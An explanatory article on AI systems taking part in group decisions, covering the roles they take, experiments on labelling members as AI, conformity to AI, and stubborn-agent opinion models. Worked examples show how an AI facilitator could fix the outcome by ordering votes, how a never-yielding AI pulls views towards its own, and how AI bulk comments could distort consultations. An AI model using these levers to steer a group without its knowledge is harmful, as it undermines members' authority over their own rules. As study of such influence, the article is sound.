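# AI participants in group deliberation and their influence on the rules groups choose

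## What does it mean for an AI to take part in a group's decision?

Groups such as committees, juries and neighbours who share a well usually make decisions through a mixture of discussion and voting. An AI participant is an AI system that contributes to such a decision in any role. It might argue in the discussion, chair it, write the text that the group votes on, speak for someone absent or cast a vote. Most AI participants are large language models, which can join a conversation because they have learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

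Some group decisions settle a single matter, such as which candidate to hire for a job. In a rule choice, the group adopts a standing rule that will bind its members, such as one about who may draw water and on which days. Both normally involve deliberation, a discussion in which people exchange reasons before they decide, so an AI that changes the deliberation may change the rule.

### Where AI enters a rule choice

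Groups choose a rule in roughly four stages, although they often return to earlier ones. First, someone sets the agenda, which includes the list of options the group will consider and, as *Complexities of Majority Voting* uses the term, the order of the votes. Members then discuss the options, and someone puts the rule into writing. The last stage is aggregation, which combines the members' opinions into one result, usually by a vote.

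AI could be used at all of these stages. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites a survey by McKinney that lists eleven possible uses during a citizens' assembly (a body of ordinary citizens that meets to advise on policy), from helping with the agenda to writing consensus statements.

An AI can be a discussant, a member that argues and asks questions like anyone else. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put such members into ten-minute text chats under names like Kevin and Stuart, with instructions to be either supportive or contrarian. An AI can also be a facilitator, which manages the discussion without favouring any outcome. The two roles can overlap. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a facilitator that summarised the chat and prompted quiet members, as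 a chair ordinarily does, but also played devil's advocate and raised an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) places such roles along a range, from facilitators that monitor participation to surrogates that attend a meeting in a person's place. In one system, the surrogate has that person's appearance and voice.

At the drafting stage, the AI is usually a consensus tool, software that turns many people's opinions into statements meant to win wide agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a human facilitator edits the AI's drafts before the group sees them. Even then, drafting is still partly agenda setting, because members can vote only on the wording they are given.

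Public bodies often publish a draft rule and invite comments. At this stage an AI can be a mass submitter, writing comments in bulk. It doesn't take part in any discussion, and any effect it has comes from changing what officials believe the public thinks. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that agencies already struggle to extract much from huge volumes of often duplicate comments.

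A delegate is an AI agent that speaks, votes or does both on behalf of a particular person. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a loop in which a person writes their own input, the agent deliberates while that person is away, and the person can then inspect and correct what the agent said in their name. An AI voter has its own vote, whose influence depends heavily on the voting rule. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to prompt reflection, summarise contributions and keep the exchange civil, but to stay out of the formal decision.

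### Influence as a difference

An AI participant's influence is the difference between what a group decides with the AI present and what it would have decided without it. Nobody can observe both decisions for the same group, because its members cannot undo the experience of having already decided once. Researchers therefore randomly assign many similar groups to work with or without an AI, and compare the results. This gives the average influence but not the influence on any particular group, and the average can be near zero even if the AI shifts different groups' decisions a lot in opposite directions.

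Córdova and colleagues ran an experiment with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty post. The task was a "hidden profile", in which members shared some facts and held others privately. Each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Without a facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent). With an AI facilitator, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent), both when the AI wrote to the whole group and when it wrote privately to each member. The AI facilitator therefore raised the share of correct groups by about 24 percentage points.

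People exchanged a similar number of messages in all the groups, so measuring the amount of talk would not have detected the AI's influence. Influence is also different from accuracy. The AI's influence improved accuracy in this case, even though the AI did not know which candidate was best, but a facilitator could just as well lead a group away from a right answer. Many rule choices have no right answer, yet influence on them can still be measured as a shift in which rules groups adopt.

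An AI facilitator's popularity is also a poor guide to its influence on a group's decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people, again in groups of three, divided a real donation budget among charities. The AI facilitators did not significantly raise agreement within the groups, but participants preferred having them. The facilitators also shifted the shares of certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, which a satisfaction survey would not have detected.

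"Without the AI" can mean more than one thing, and the choice affects what an experiment measures. Both of these teams used groups with no facilitator as their baseline, partly because few ordinary meetings have one. The difference they found therefore combines the effect of having any facilitator with the effect of that facilitator being an AI. Yan and colleagues compared groups of three people with groups in which an AI filled one or two of the three seats, so their baseline is a human in the same seat. A residents' association deciding whether to let an AI chair its meetings would want to know which comparison produced a given result.

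Influence in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself, but it is undue when the group has not authorised it, cannot see it, or would reject it if its members understood it.

### How members of a group move one another

Long before language models existed, the social psychology paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two ways one group member's view can shift another's. Under informational influence, a person takes what someone else says as evidence about the world, as when a resident votes for water meters because a neighbour has studied the leaks. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what others expect, to win their approval or to avoid standing out, as when a resident votes for the meters so as not to be the only objector.

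Deutsch and Gerard used a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Several people, following the experimenter's instructions, all give the same wrong answer about which of three lines matches a given line. The participant then makes the same judgement, which is easy. Participants in Asch's own study went along with the error in 37 per cent of trials on average, a figure cited in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). Deutsch and Gerard kept the lines and the wrong answers the same and varied the social setting. Over 24 trials with wrong answers, students who sat face to face with the others made 7.08 conforming errors on average, and students who answered by button from behind partitions made 5.92. The experimenters told some of the students behind partitions that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47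 errors, although each error hurt their team's chances. Nearly half of them mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others. Most of the increase looks normative, since the evidence had not changed.

When students wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper before seeing anyone else's, their average number of errors fell below three.

Informational influence normally changes people's private opinions, according to *Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, whereas normative influence comes from the wish to belong. A secret ballot should therefore weaken normative influence but do little to reduce informational influence.

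It is less settled whether an AI can exert both informational and normative influence. In the research that Tsuchiya and Baba review, people conform to robots less than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but informational conformity to robots grows stronger when the task is uncertain. Normative conformity to machines is generally weaker and can rise when the machine looks or behaves more like a person. In their own experiment, panels of AI advisers gave 348 participants predictions on matters such as a stranger's income. High agreement among the advisers led people to rely on them too much, and a single dissenting adviser eased the pressure. By contrast, in an earlier study they discuss, on contested social issues, people did not treat agreement among AIs as extra evidence, and if they yielded at all, it was out of a sense of belonging. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the absence of a right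 answer may explain the difference. If so, choosing rules is probably more like the social issues, at least where the dispute is about fairness rather than facts. AI members are also open to social pressure, as *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports, so a discussion can change the AI's position as well as the people's.

### Why a standing rule matters more

A small influence on a rule has more effect than the same influence on a one-off decision, because the group applies the rule repeatedly. If a rule allots water every week for ten years and slightly favours one household, that household benefits about 520 times. The members may also stop noticing the bias, because they no longer discuss how the water is allotted.

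Rules can also change who makes later decisions. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, treat this as a central feature of collective decisions over time, because today's decision fixes both the procedures for later ones and the distribution of power among those who will make them. Suppose a water rule lets only households that paid for the pump vote on amendments. Residents who didn't pay then can't vote to repeal the rule, even if it harms them. If that clause was included because an AI suggested it, the AI would have influenced every later vote on the rule, including votes held after the group stopped using the AI.

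### Five residents and three water rules

An AI may need to do very little to affect a group's decision, as a small example shows. Five residents share a well. Rule A gives every household equal hours at the pump, rule B divides the water according to the size of each plot, and rule C meters the water and charges by the litre. Two residents rank the rules A, B, C. Two rank them B, C, A. One ranks them C, A, B.

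If the residents compare the rules in pairs, A beats B by 3 votes to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. Whichever rule they adopt, a majority would prefer another. Majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when every individual's ranking is consistent, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

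Suppose that they vote on two rules first and then put the winner against the third. There are three possible orders.

| Order of votes | First vote | Second vote | Rule adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, then the winner against C | A wins 3–2 | C beats A 3–2 | C |
| B against C, then the winner against A | B wins 4–1 | A beats B 3–2 | A |
| C against A, then the winner against B | C wins 3–2 | B beats C 4–1 | B |

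The rule that enters last wins every time, so whoever sets the order picks the rule.

Without an AI, the residents would vote first on A against B and end up with C. If an AI facilitator proposed starting with B against C, perhaps only because that seemed a tidy way to run the meeting, the result would be A, even though no resident had changed their mind.

An AI discussant could reach the same result by persuasion. It would have to convince one resident who ranks the rules B, C, A that meters cost more than they save, and so change that person's ranking to B, A, C. Rule A would then beat C by 3 to 2 and still beat B by 3 to 2. This would remove the cycle, so A would win under all three orders.

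If an AI had a sixth vote of its own and backed A throughout, A would beat B 4–2 and then tie with C 3–3. If ties go to the winner of the previous vote, the residents would adopt A. The AI might instead hold one of the five existing votes, as delegate for a resident who ranks the rules B, C, A. If it wrongly took that person to prefer A to C, it would turn a 3–2 win for C into a 3–2 win for A. Its vote would be pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome given how the others vote.

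The example assumes that residents vote sincerely, for whichever of the two rules they like better, but they might look ahead. The two who rank the rules A, B, C can see that A will lose to C, their last choice, in the second vote. If they vote for B at the start, B survives and goes on to beat C. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* summarises a body of theory in which an agenda setter has near-dictatorial power over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. The same article argues that the setter's power grows again under the more varied agendas that real legislatures use. If all five residents look ahead, the three orders in the table yield B, C and A respectively, so a setter who expects this can still obtain any of the three rules. Outside theory, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), research that began with a flying club's vote on its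 fleet of aircraft, concluded that controlling the agenda appears to be enough by itself to control a decision in some range of circumstances, though the limits of that range were still unknown.

Cycles are the exception. With five voters, three options and every ranking equally likely, 540 of the 7,776 possible combinations of rankings produce one, or about 7 per cent. The share grows with more voters and more options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can lower it a good deal. Discussion may lower it further. Suppose the residents came to agree that their dispute was about a single quantity, such as how many litres a day each household may draw, and each liked an option less the further it lay from their own ideal. No cycle could then arise, and the favourite of the resident whose ideal was in the middle would beat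 every alternative. Evidence from deliberative polls, which record participants' preferences before and after a structured discussion, is consistent with this effect but far from conclusive. An AI facilitator that helped the group towards such a common scale would make the order of votes matter less. It would also have influenced which scale the group used, and a different scale could put a different resident in the middle.

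## Does it matter whether the group knows that a member is an AI?

If residents know that a participant is an AI, they might ignore an argument against water meters that they would have accepted from a neighbour. They might instead give the argument more weight, because an AI has no plot of its own to water. A participant's framing is how it is described to the others, for example as human, as an independent AI or as someone's AI delegate.

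### Changing the label and nothing else

To measure the effect of knowing that a member is an AI, researchers keep that member's behaviour the same and vary only what they tell the rest of the group. Simply comparing groups that include an AI with groups that include another person would mix this effect with differences in behaviour, since the AI may write faster or concede more readily. Some researchers fill every seat with a person and label some of them as AI. Others give one seat to a simple program and tell some groups that it is human and others that it is an AI. Any difference in how groups treat the two labels must then come from what the members believe. Both methods rely on deception, so researchers usually ask participants afterwards whether they doubted what they were told.

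Such an experiment measures how much the label increases or reduces an AI's influence. Even if the label made no difference, an AI could still have a great deal of influence through what it says.

### Dividing twelve points

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used only human players in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. Their 2,234 participants, recruited in the United States, played an online game in groups of three. In each round, a group had 12 points to divide. Players could not chat, but moved around a grid where each cell represented a possible division. Any two players could settle the round by staying on the same cell for ten seconds. The third could join them there, but a player outside the final agreement got nothing. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and steadily lost value, reaching zero after two minutes. Each group played ten rounds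 with the same members and labels, and the researchers paid a bonus for one round picked at random.

The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI" and the player's own position "You". Players did not know which label the others saw for them, so that label could not directly change their behaviour. It could do so indirectly, since a player who kept receiving poor offers might start to bargain differently.

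In groups with both labels, the players shown as AI earned about 18 per cent less.

| Groups with both labels | Shown as human | Shown as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

The gap has two parts, because average earnings are the chance of being in the agreement multiplied by the average earnings of those in it. The chance of being included differed by 4.7 percentage points, which accounts for 4.4 pence per round at an included player's average earnings of about 93 pence. Earnings when included differed by 12.3 pence, which accounts for 10.6 pence per round at the average inclusion rate of about 86 per cent. Worse terms therefore account for about 71 per cent of the gap and exclusion for 29 per cent. This split is only descriptive, because a player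 might get into an agreement by accepting very little.

It still matters to anyone checking whether a group treats its members fairly. A record of who took part in each agreement would have missed most of the disadvantage. Women also earned less than men in an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, which Godazgar and colleagues cite, but mostly because the others left them out of agreements.

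In their first offers, players shown as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the one shown as human and 2.39 to the one shown as AI. Players shown as AI made a similar distinction, offering 3.23 and 2.58, which is unsurprising because they didn't know they had been labelled as AI. Even when all three players accepted a division, those shown as AI earned about 12 pence less.

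Godazgar and colleagues can't tell whether players expected an AI to settle for less or thought they owed it less. If players had only misjudged what an AI would accept, ten rounds with opponents who bargained like people should have corrected them, but the gap did not clearly narrow. The expectation may still have been partly self-fulfilling, because a player who gets low offers may learn to accept them.

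Of the participants who answered a question about the deception, only 9.2 per cent said they had doubted that the opponents labelled as AI were AI. Such doubts would probably have made the gap smaller. Dropouts are a bigger concern, because nearly a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group are missing from the final sample, and the published counts don't show whether people left more often under one label than the other.

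### Paying into a shared pot

The label had no such effect in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, January 2026), which two of the same researchers co-wrote. The experiment used a public goods game, which models anything that benefits every member whether or not they helped pay for it, such as the upkeep of a well. Each of four players received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four.

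A player who put in one token got only 0.375 of a token back, so each player earned most by contributing nothing. Each player ended the round with 100 tokens if all four contributed nothing, and with 150 if all four contributed everything. A free-rider among three full contributors would end with 212.5 tokens, and the others with 112.5.

The 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Some groups were told that the fourth player was an AI, and others that it was human. After each round, the players saw the group's total but not each member's contribution.

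Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to between 30 and 40, as is usual in this game. Average contributions under the two labels differed by 0.4 of a token. Mutzner and colleagues also ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. Participants later made a single decision about whether to cooperate with one other member of the group, and that did not depend on the label either.

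This result may not firmly rule out an effect, for two reasons. The researchers chose the 5-token limit after registering their plan. Their statistical model also accounts for links between one person's choices across rounds, but not for the influence of three people in the same group on one another, which probably makes the result look more precise than it is. Some participants (18.6 per cent) had doubted the description of their group. When the researchers excluded them, they still found no significant label effect, but the estimate was less precise.

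### Why the label mattered in only one of the games

Mutzner and colleagues' explanation is that anonymous, pooled feedback hid who had done what. If the total was low, players couldn't know whether to blame the AI or one of the people, so they responded to the group as a whole. Consistent with this, the bot's strategy made no clear difference to what people contributed, even though one version gave everything and another gave nothing. If people could not pick out even such extreme behaviour, they had little to connect with the AI label. But this also means that the experiment was a weak test of whether the label matters. Testing the explanation would require a version with visible individual contributions, which the researchers did not run.

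The two games also differ in whether a player can penalize the AI without also penalizing the humans. In the bargaining game, a player could take a point from the opponent shown as AI and give it to the one shown as human. In the public goods game, anyone who held back tokens to avoid benefiting the AI would have hurt the two other people just as much. A useful experiment would show players every contribution but keep the pot shared. If the label still made no difference, players' inability to single out the AI would be a better explanation than their inability to see what it did.

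Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority in the group may have reduced the effect. The bargaining results count against this, since the gap there was nearly twice as large in groups with two players shown as human as in groups with one.

When people cooperate less with a machine, they may be reacting partly to how it behaves and not only to the fact that it is a machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Participants exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds and knew whether their partners were people or language models. They cooperated about as often with "fair" AI agents, which weighed both sides' interests and occasionally broke a promise, as with other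 people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated. The main results were the same when the researchers repeated the experiment without revealing what the partners were.

Labelling a bot as an AI can also make little difference to its effect on a group discussion when all its messages are visible. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, put a bot called Alex into ten-minute chats about whether medicine should use AI. Alex raised an argument nobody had made yet three times in each chat. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, the researchers called Alex a moderator, an AI moderator or an AI participant, or gave only its name. Groups without Alex mentioned 15.4 distinct arguments on average, compared with 17.4 when it was called a moderator and 16.6 when it was called an AI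 moderator. The difference between those two labels was not statistically significant.

This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that a label matters whenever people can see who did what. The effect on individual participants was about a third smaller for the AI moderator, and the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction of that size. As an ordinary participant, Alex did not significantly increase the number of arguments people made, whichever description was used, so an AI label had no clear effect to reduce. Vuk and colleagues also counted arguments, and people may repeat an AI's argument without letting it change their vote.

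*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 162 studies of one-to-one interactions in which a human partner and an artificial one performed the same role equally well. People were less generous and less morally engaged with artificial partners than with human ones, but they trusted them about as much and adapted their own views and behaviour to them to a similar degree. The search ended in February 2024, so the review largely predates current AI systems, and none of the interactions involved a group. Still, the results suggest that knowing a member is an AI affects what people are willing to give it more than how much they let it influence them.

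### Changing people's answers

An AI's ability to sway people on a moral question may depend on whether it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted Asch's line experiment to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The 165 participants, in Russia, included a control group that answered without hearing anyone else. The others each went through 18 dilemmas, and in 12 of these they first heard answers that went against what people like them usually think.

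Some participants joined a video call with six people who secretly followed a script and all gave the same answer. Others heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI, which gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. All participants then answered aloud and filled in a private form.

On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the human group scored 1.12, the AI that gave reasons 1.23 and the AI that gave none 1.56. Giving reasons clearly made the AI more influential. The AI that gave reasons was not significantly less influential than the six people, but with about 40 people in each condition, the true difference between them could be as large as the difference between the two AIs.

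The groups differed much more in how often spoken and private answers matched. In the human group, 56 per cent of the answers people gave aloud did not match what they wrote on their forms, compared with 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with the AI that did not. Much of the human majority's effect therefore looks normative, in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. One participant who heard the AI without reasons said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The 0.8 per cent figure is less informative, because people who were not much influenced had little to hide. The AI with reasons did influence people, and what they wrote privately almost always matched what they had said aloud.

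A secret ballot might therefore free the residents from their neighbours' pressure but not from a view an AI had argued them into. Venerina and colleagues suggest that the change may last beyond the interaction, but they did not test this. Their experiment also does not isolate the effect of the label, because participants faced six people on video in one condition and a single voice in the others, so the source, the number of sources and the medium all changed together.

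An AI may fail to persuade people even when they aren't told it is an AI. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) ran six-player games in which players debated which diet best combined nutrition with care for the climate. Players had an hour to talk one to one by text, and they earned points for changing someone's mind and for holding the most common opinion at the end. In 17 of the 37 games, three of the players were AI agents built on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which the human players learned only at the end. In all-human games, people changed their opinion on 32 of the 250 occasions when they could report a change after a conversation, compared with 4 of 134 after people talked to an agent. The researchers estimated from their model that the odds of a change were about six times lower after a conversation with an agent.

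In an experiment by Flamino and colleagues, fourteen players worked out that they were talking to an agent, in some cases because it greeted them again halfway through a conversation or argued with itself. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so that result is out of date. The researchers kept the agents' identity secret because they feared that people would otherwise discount the agents' arguments, so we can't tell from their experiment how much a label would have reduced the agents' influence.

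Later work found that hidden AI members could considerably affect a group. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, 905 people took part in ten-minute group chats. One contrarian AI in a group with two people made them feel less safe speaking up, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. It also lowered independent raters' scores for the quality of the discussion, while a supportive AI raised them. But people who had worked with the contrarian AI on a survival puzzle improved their own answers more than people in all-human groups. The effects on safety and discussion quality remained after the researchers allowed for how well each participant could tell AI from human teammates, which most could not do reliably. No group knew about its AI, so the experiment leaves open whether a label would have weakened the effects.

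The experiments give the clearest evidence of a label penalty when members are dividing something up and can give less to the AI and more to someone else. They show little sign of one when everyone shares the result equally, or when the AI offers an argument that people can judge for themselves. An AI that gives only an opinion, without an argument, seems to be in a weaker position, at least on moral questions, though nobody has yet tested this by changing only the label. Many rule choices involve both weighing arguments and dividing something up. The residents may treat an AI's argument about whether meters would reduce leaks much as they would a neighbour's, but the label is more likely to matter when they decide how many hours each household gets at the pump.

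### When the AI represents a person

Godazgar and colleagues reasonably expected groups to take into account that a person loses something when their AI delegate gets fewer pump hours, whereas an independent AI loses nothing it needs. They told half of their groups that some players might be AI agents trained on human play, and the other half that some players might have handed their decisions to such an agent. The gap between the labels was 16.0 pence per round under the first description and 14.8 under the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

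The researchers had set a threshold in advance for differences too small to matter, which came to about 7 pence. Their results narrowly failed to rule out an improvement of that size, which would be almost half of the gap. Calling the AI a delegate therefore did not clearly help, but it might help somewhat.

In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants were considerably more generous to a machine when they knew a person would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. Godazgar and colleagues described who made the decisions, whereas von Schenk and colleagues described who got the money. A group that uses delegates might therefore do better to state plainly which household the result will affect, although nobody has shown that this works when three or more parties bargain.

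A person who speaks through an AI can have their views discounted, as well as lose money. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) summarises an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In some groups, an AI passed on the junior's views anonymously to protect them from the seniors' disapproval. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored even though the group had received their opinions. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that members with this support participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied with how the group decided.

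When the AI instead posted its own counterarguments, satisfaction rose. The seniors got their way in about 80 per cent of decisions across all conditions, so neither kind of support gave the juniors much more influence, though with so few groups the experiment could have missed a modest change in the decisions. The contrast in how the juniors felt still suggests that a group can tolerate an AI's own objections while dismissing a member's objection because an AI delivered it. Residents who can't attend the meeting, perhaps because of shift work or illness, have the most reason to send a delegate, so they would be the most exposed to both kinds of loss.

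## What happens when AI members hold their position or grow in number?

A resident who has argued for water meters all evening will often compromise just to end the meeting. An AI member can repeat its position indefinitely, and a group or an outsider can easily add more copies of that member.

### A member that never moves

Suppose each of the five residents has a view on meters somewhere between 0 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favour). In a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, members update their views in rounds. Each takes a weighted average of everyone's current views, their own included:

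xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is member i's view after t rounds and wᵢⱼ is the weight i gives to member j. Each member's weights add up to 1.

Suppose the residents all start at 0, and an AI joins them at 1 and stays there. Each resident gives the AI a weight of 0.05 and divides the other 0.95 among the residents. Their average in each round is then 0.95 times the previous average, plus 0.05. It reaches 0.40 after ten rounds, passes 0.5 in the fourteenth and tends to 1. If the residents gave the AI a weight of only 0.01, their average would be about 0.10 after ten rounds but would still tend to 1, so the weight affects only how long convergence takes. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) showed that this convergence on a single stubborn member holds under weaker assumptions than earlier work had needed.

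Real people rarely forget where they started. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a survey of such models, describes how Friedkin and Johnsen extended DeGroot's model to allow for this:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − θᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + θᵢ xᵢ(0)

The new term θᵢ is member i's stubbornness, the weight i gives to their own starting view. A member with θ = 0 behaves as in DeGroot's model, and a member with θ = 1, like the AI here, never changes its view. If each resident has θ = 0.2, their new average is 0.8 × (0.95 × the old average + 0.05), which is 0.76 times the old average plus 0.04. It stops changing at 0.04 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.17. The AI's weight now affects the residents' final average as well as how fast they reach it. Doubling that weight to 0.10 would raise the final average to about 0.29.

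This protection may not last beyond one meeting. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version for a series of discussions, in which people begin each one with the views they held at the end of the last. If every discussion runs until views settle, the residents finish the first at 0.17, the second at 0.31, the third at 0.42 and the fourth at 0.52. Their views keep moving even though they stay equally stubborn, because each discussion changes the view they hold to in the next. A group that reopens its water rule every year might therefore be more exposed to an unyielding AI than one that meets once.

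An equally stubborn resident would change the result substantially. In DeGroot's model, if one resident never moved from 0 and the others gave that resident and the AI a weight of 0.05 each, the others would settle at 0.5.

The formulas leave out most of what happens at a meeting, including the arguments people make. An AI that repeats one sentence therefore has the same effect as an AI that brings new evidence each round. The weights also never change, whereas people may stop listening to someone who never concedes anything. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) covers models in which members ignore views too far from their own, and in such a model the residents might give the AI no weight. The formulas don't include a vote either. If residents vote for meters only when their view is above 0.5, an average of 0.40 and an average of 0 produce the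 same rule.

### Groups with more and more AI members

The weight of 0.05 is only an illustration. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), people and AI members influenced one another freely, and the researchers varied how many members were AI.

Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired the members at random. Each member of a pair wrote one English sentence describing the same abstract shape, a figure made of seven flat pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more when the score was higher, so they had a reason to match their partner but not to favor a particular description. They knew that some partners might be AIs, but not which ones or how many. The AI members all ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the people came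 from universities in China.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with software that converts sentences into lists of numbers. They averaged the similarity between all pairs of members in the last round. Identical sentences would score 1.

| AI members | People | Agreement in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 |
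| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 |

Agreement rose slightly with a few AI members, fell sharply when they made up a third or a half of the group, and recovered when they were a large majority. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom. With three AI members, the AI appeared to move towards the people's way of describing the shape more than the people moved towards the AI's, although three is too few to be sure. With eight or more, people moved significantly more towards the AI members' starting point than the reverse. In the middle of the range, neither side moved far enough to meet the other.

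The curve is based on very little data. The whole project had eight conditions, including three described below, and the 127 participants are exactly enough to fill one group in each. The statistical tests compare individual members, who had spent 40 rounds imitating one another, so they cannot separate the effect of the AI share from chance differences between groups, such as whether a group happens on a catchy description early. Such a difference could easily explain the rise from 0.70 to 0.75. The fall is better supported, because two other groups with eight AI members running on the same model also ended with weak agreement.

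The recovery at 75 per cent is weak evidence about whether the group's six people agreed with each other. A group of 24 has 276 pairs, and with 18 AI members, 153 of those pairs are two AI members and only 15 are two people. Much of the agreement in that group was therefore between copies of one model.

### Whose words and whose ideas

Chen and colleagues also traced where the final descriptions came from. They took the words that appeared in all of the last five rounds and counted who had used each one in the three rounds starting with its first appearance. The researchers report that when one third of the members were AI, those members contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words.

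The formula behind that figure divides each side's count by its share of the group, so 50 per cent means that AI members and people used the words equally often per member. A score of 60.7 per cent means that AI members used the words that eventually won about one and a half times as often per member as people did. If every word had the same score, AI members would account for about 44 per cent of the early uses, which is well above their one-third share of the group but less than a majority.

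The researchers then sorted all the descriptions into clusters with similar meanings and scored ideas in the same way. Their conceptual-lexical ratio is the score for ideas divided by the score for words, with 0.01 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. A ratio above 1 means the AI members influenced the group's ideas more than its vocabulary. With eight AI members the ratio was 0.60, which implies a score for ideas of about 36 per cent. These AI members supplied more than their share of the words and less than their share of the ideas. The ratio rose to 1.24 with twelve AI members. With eighteen, it was 1.27 and the score for ideas reached 100 per cent.

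The group with 18 AI members also ended up with a different kind of description from the group with three. The lasting words included "rabbit" and "sit" where people led, and "triangle" and "square" where the AI members led. Descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 on how much they likened the shape to something in the real world, and the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Two groups could therefore have nearly equal agreement scores while agreeing on very different descriptions.

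### Holding on and giving way

Two further measures describe how members' descriptions changed from round to round. Adoption is how far a member moves towards what its partner has just said. Chen and colleagues calculate it as the rise in similarity between the member's description and its partner's from one round to the next. Persistence is how far a member keeps its own earlier position, calculated as the similarity between its descriptions in consecutive rounds. The printed adoption formula uses the partner's description from the later round, which the member could not have seen while writing its own. Unless this is a misprint, the adoption measure partly reflects the whole group drifting together, not only members copying each other.

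People adopted more than the AI members did in the first 20 rounds. Their persistence also rose more between the first and second halves of the game, by 0.143 compared with 0.059 for the AI members. The AI members' initial descriptions were much more similar to one another than people's were, as expected of copies of a single model. The AI members were therefore rather like the stubborn member in the formulas, except that there were several of them and they did change a little.

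To test whether this behaviour mattered, the researchers told the eight AI members in a new group to keep their wording stable and avoid borrowing from partners. Agreement was 9.6 per cent lower than in the original group of eight, and the conceptual-lexical ratio rose from 0.60 to 1.30. In another group, they told the AI members to imitate their partners. Agreement did not change significantly, and the ratio fell to 0.34. Persistence seems to have increased the AI members' influence over ideas but reduced agreement, as the middle of the curve would suggest. But each instruction was again tested in only one group, and the ratio can rise because the score for words falls, even if the AI members' influence over ideas does not increase.

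A smaller version of the model (7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion) had less effect. With eight such members, agreement was 0.73 and the ratio was 0.46. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's inconsistent wording, which left people free to converge among themselves. If they are right, the share of AI members at which a group's agreement breaks down will depend on the model. Current models are far more capable than either of these and can keep to a position much more reliably.

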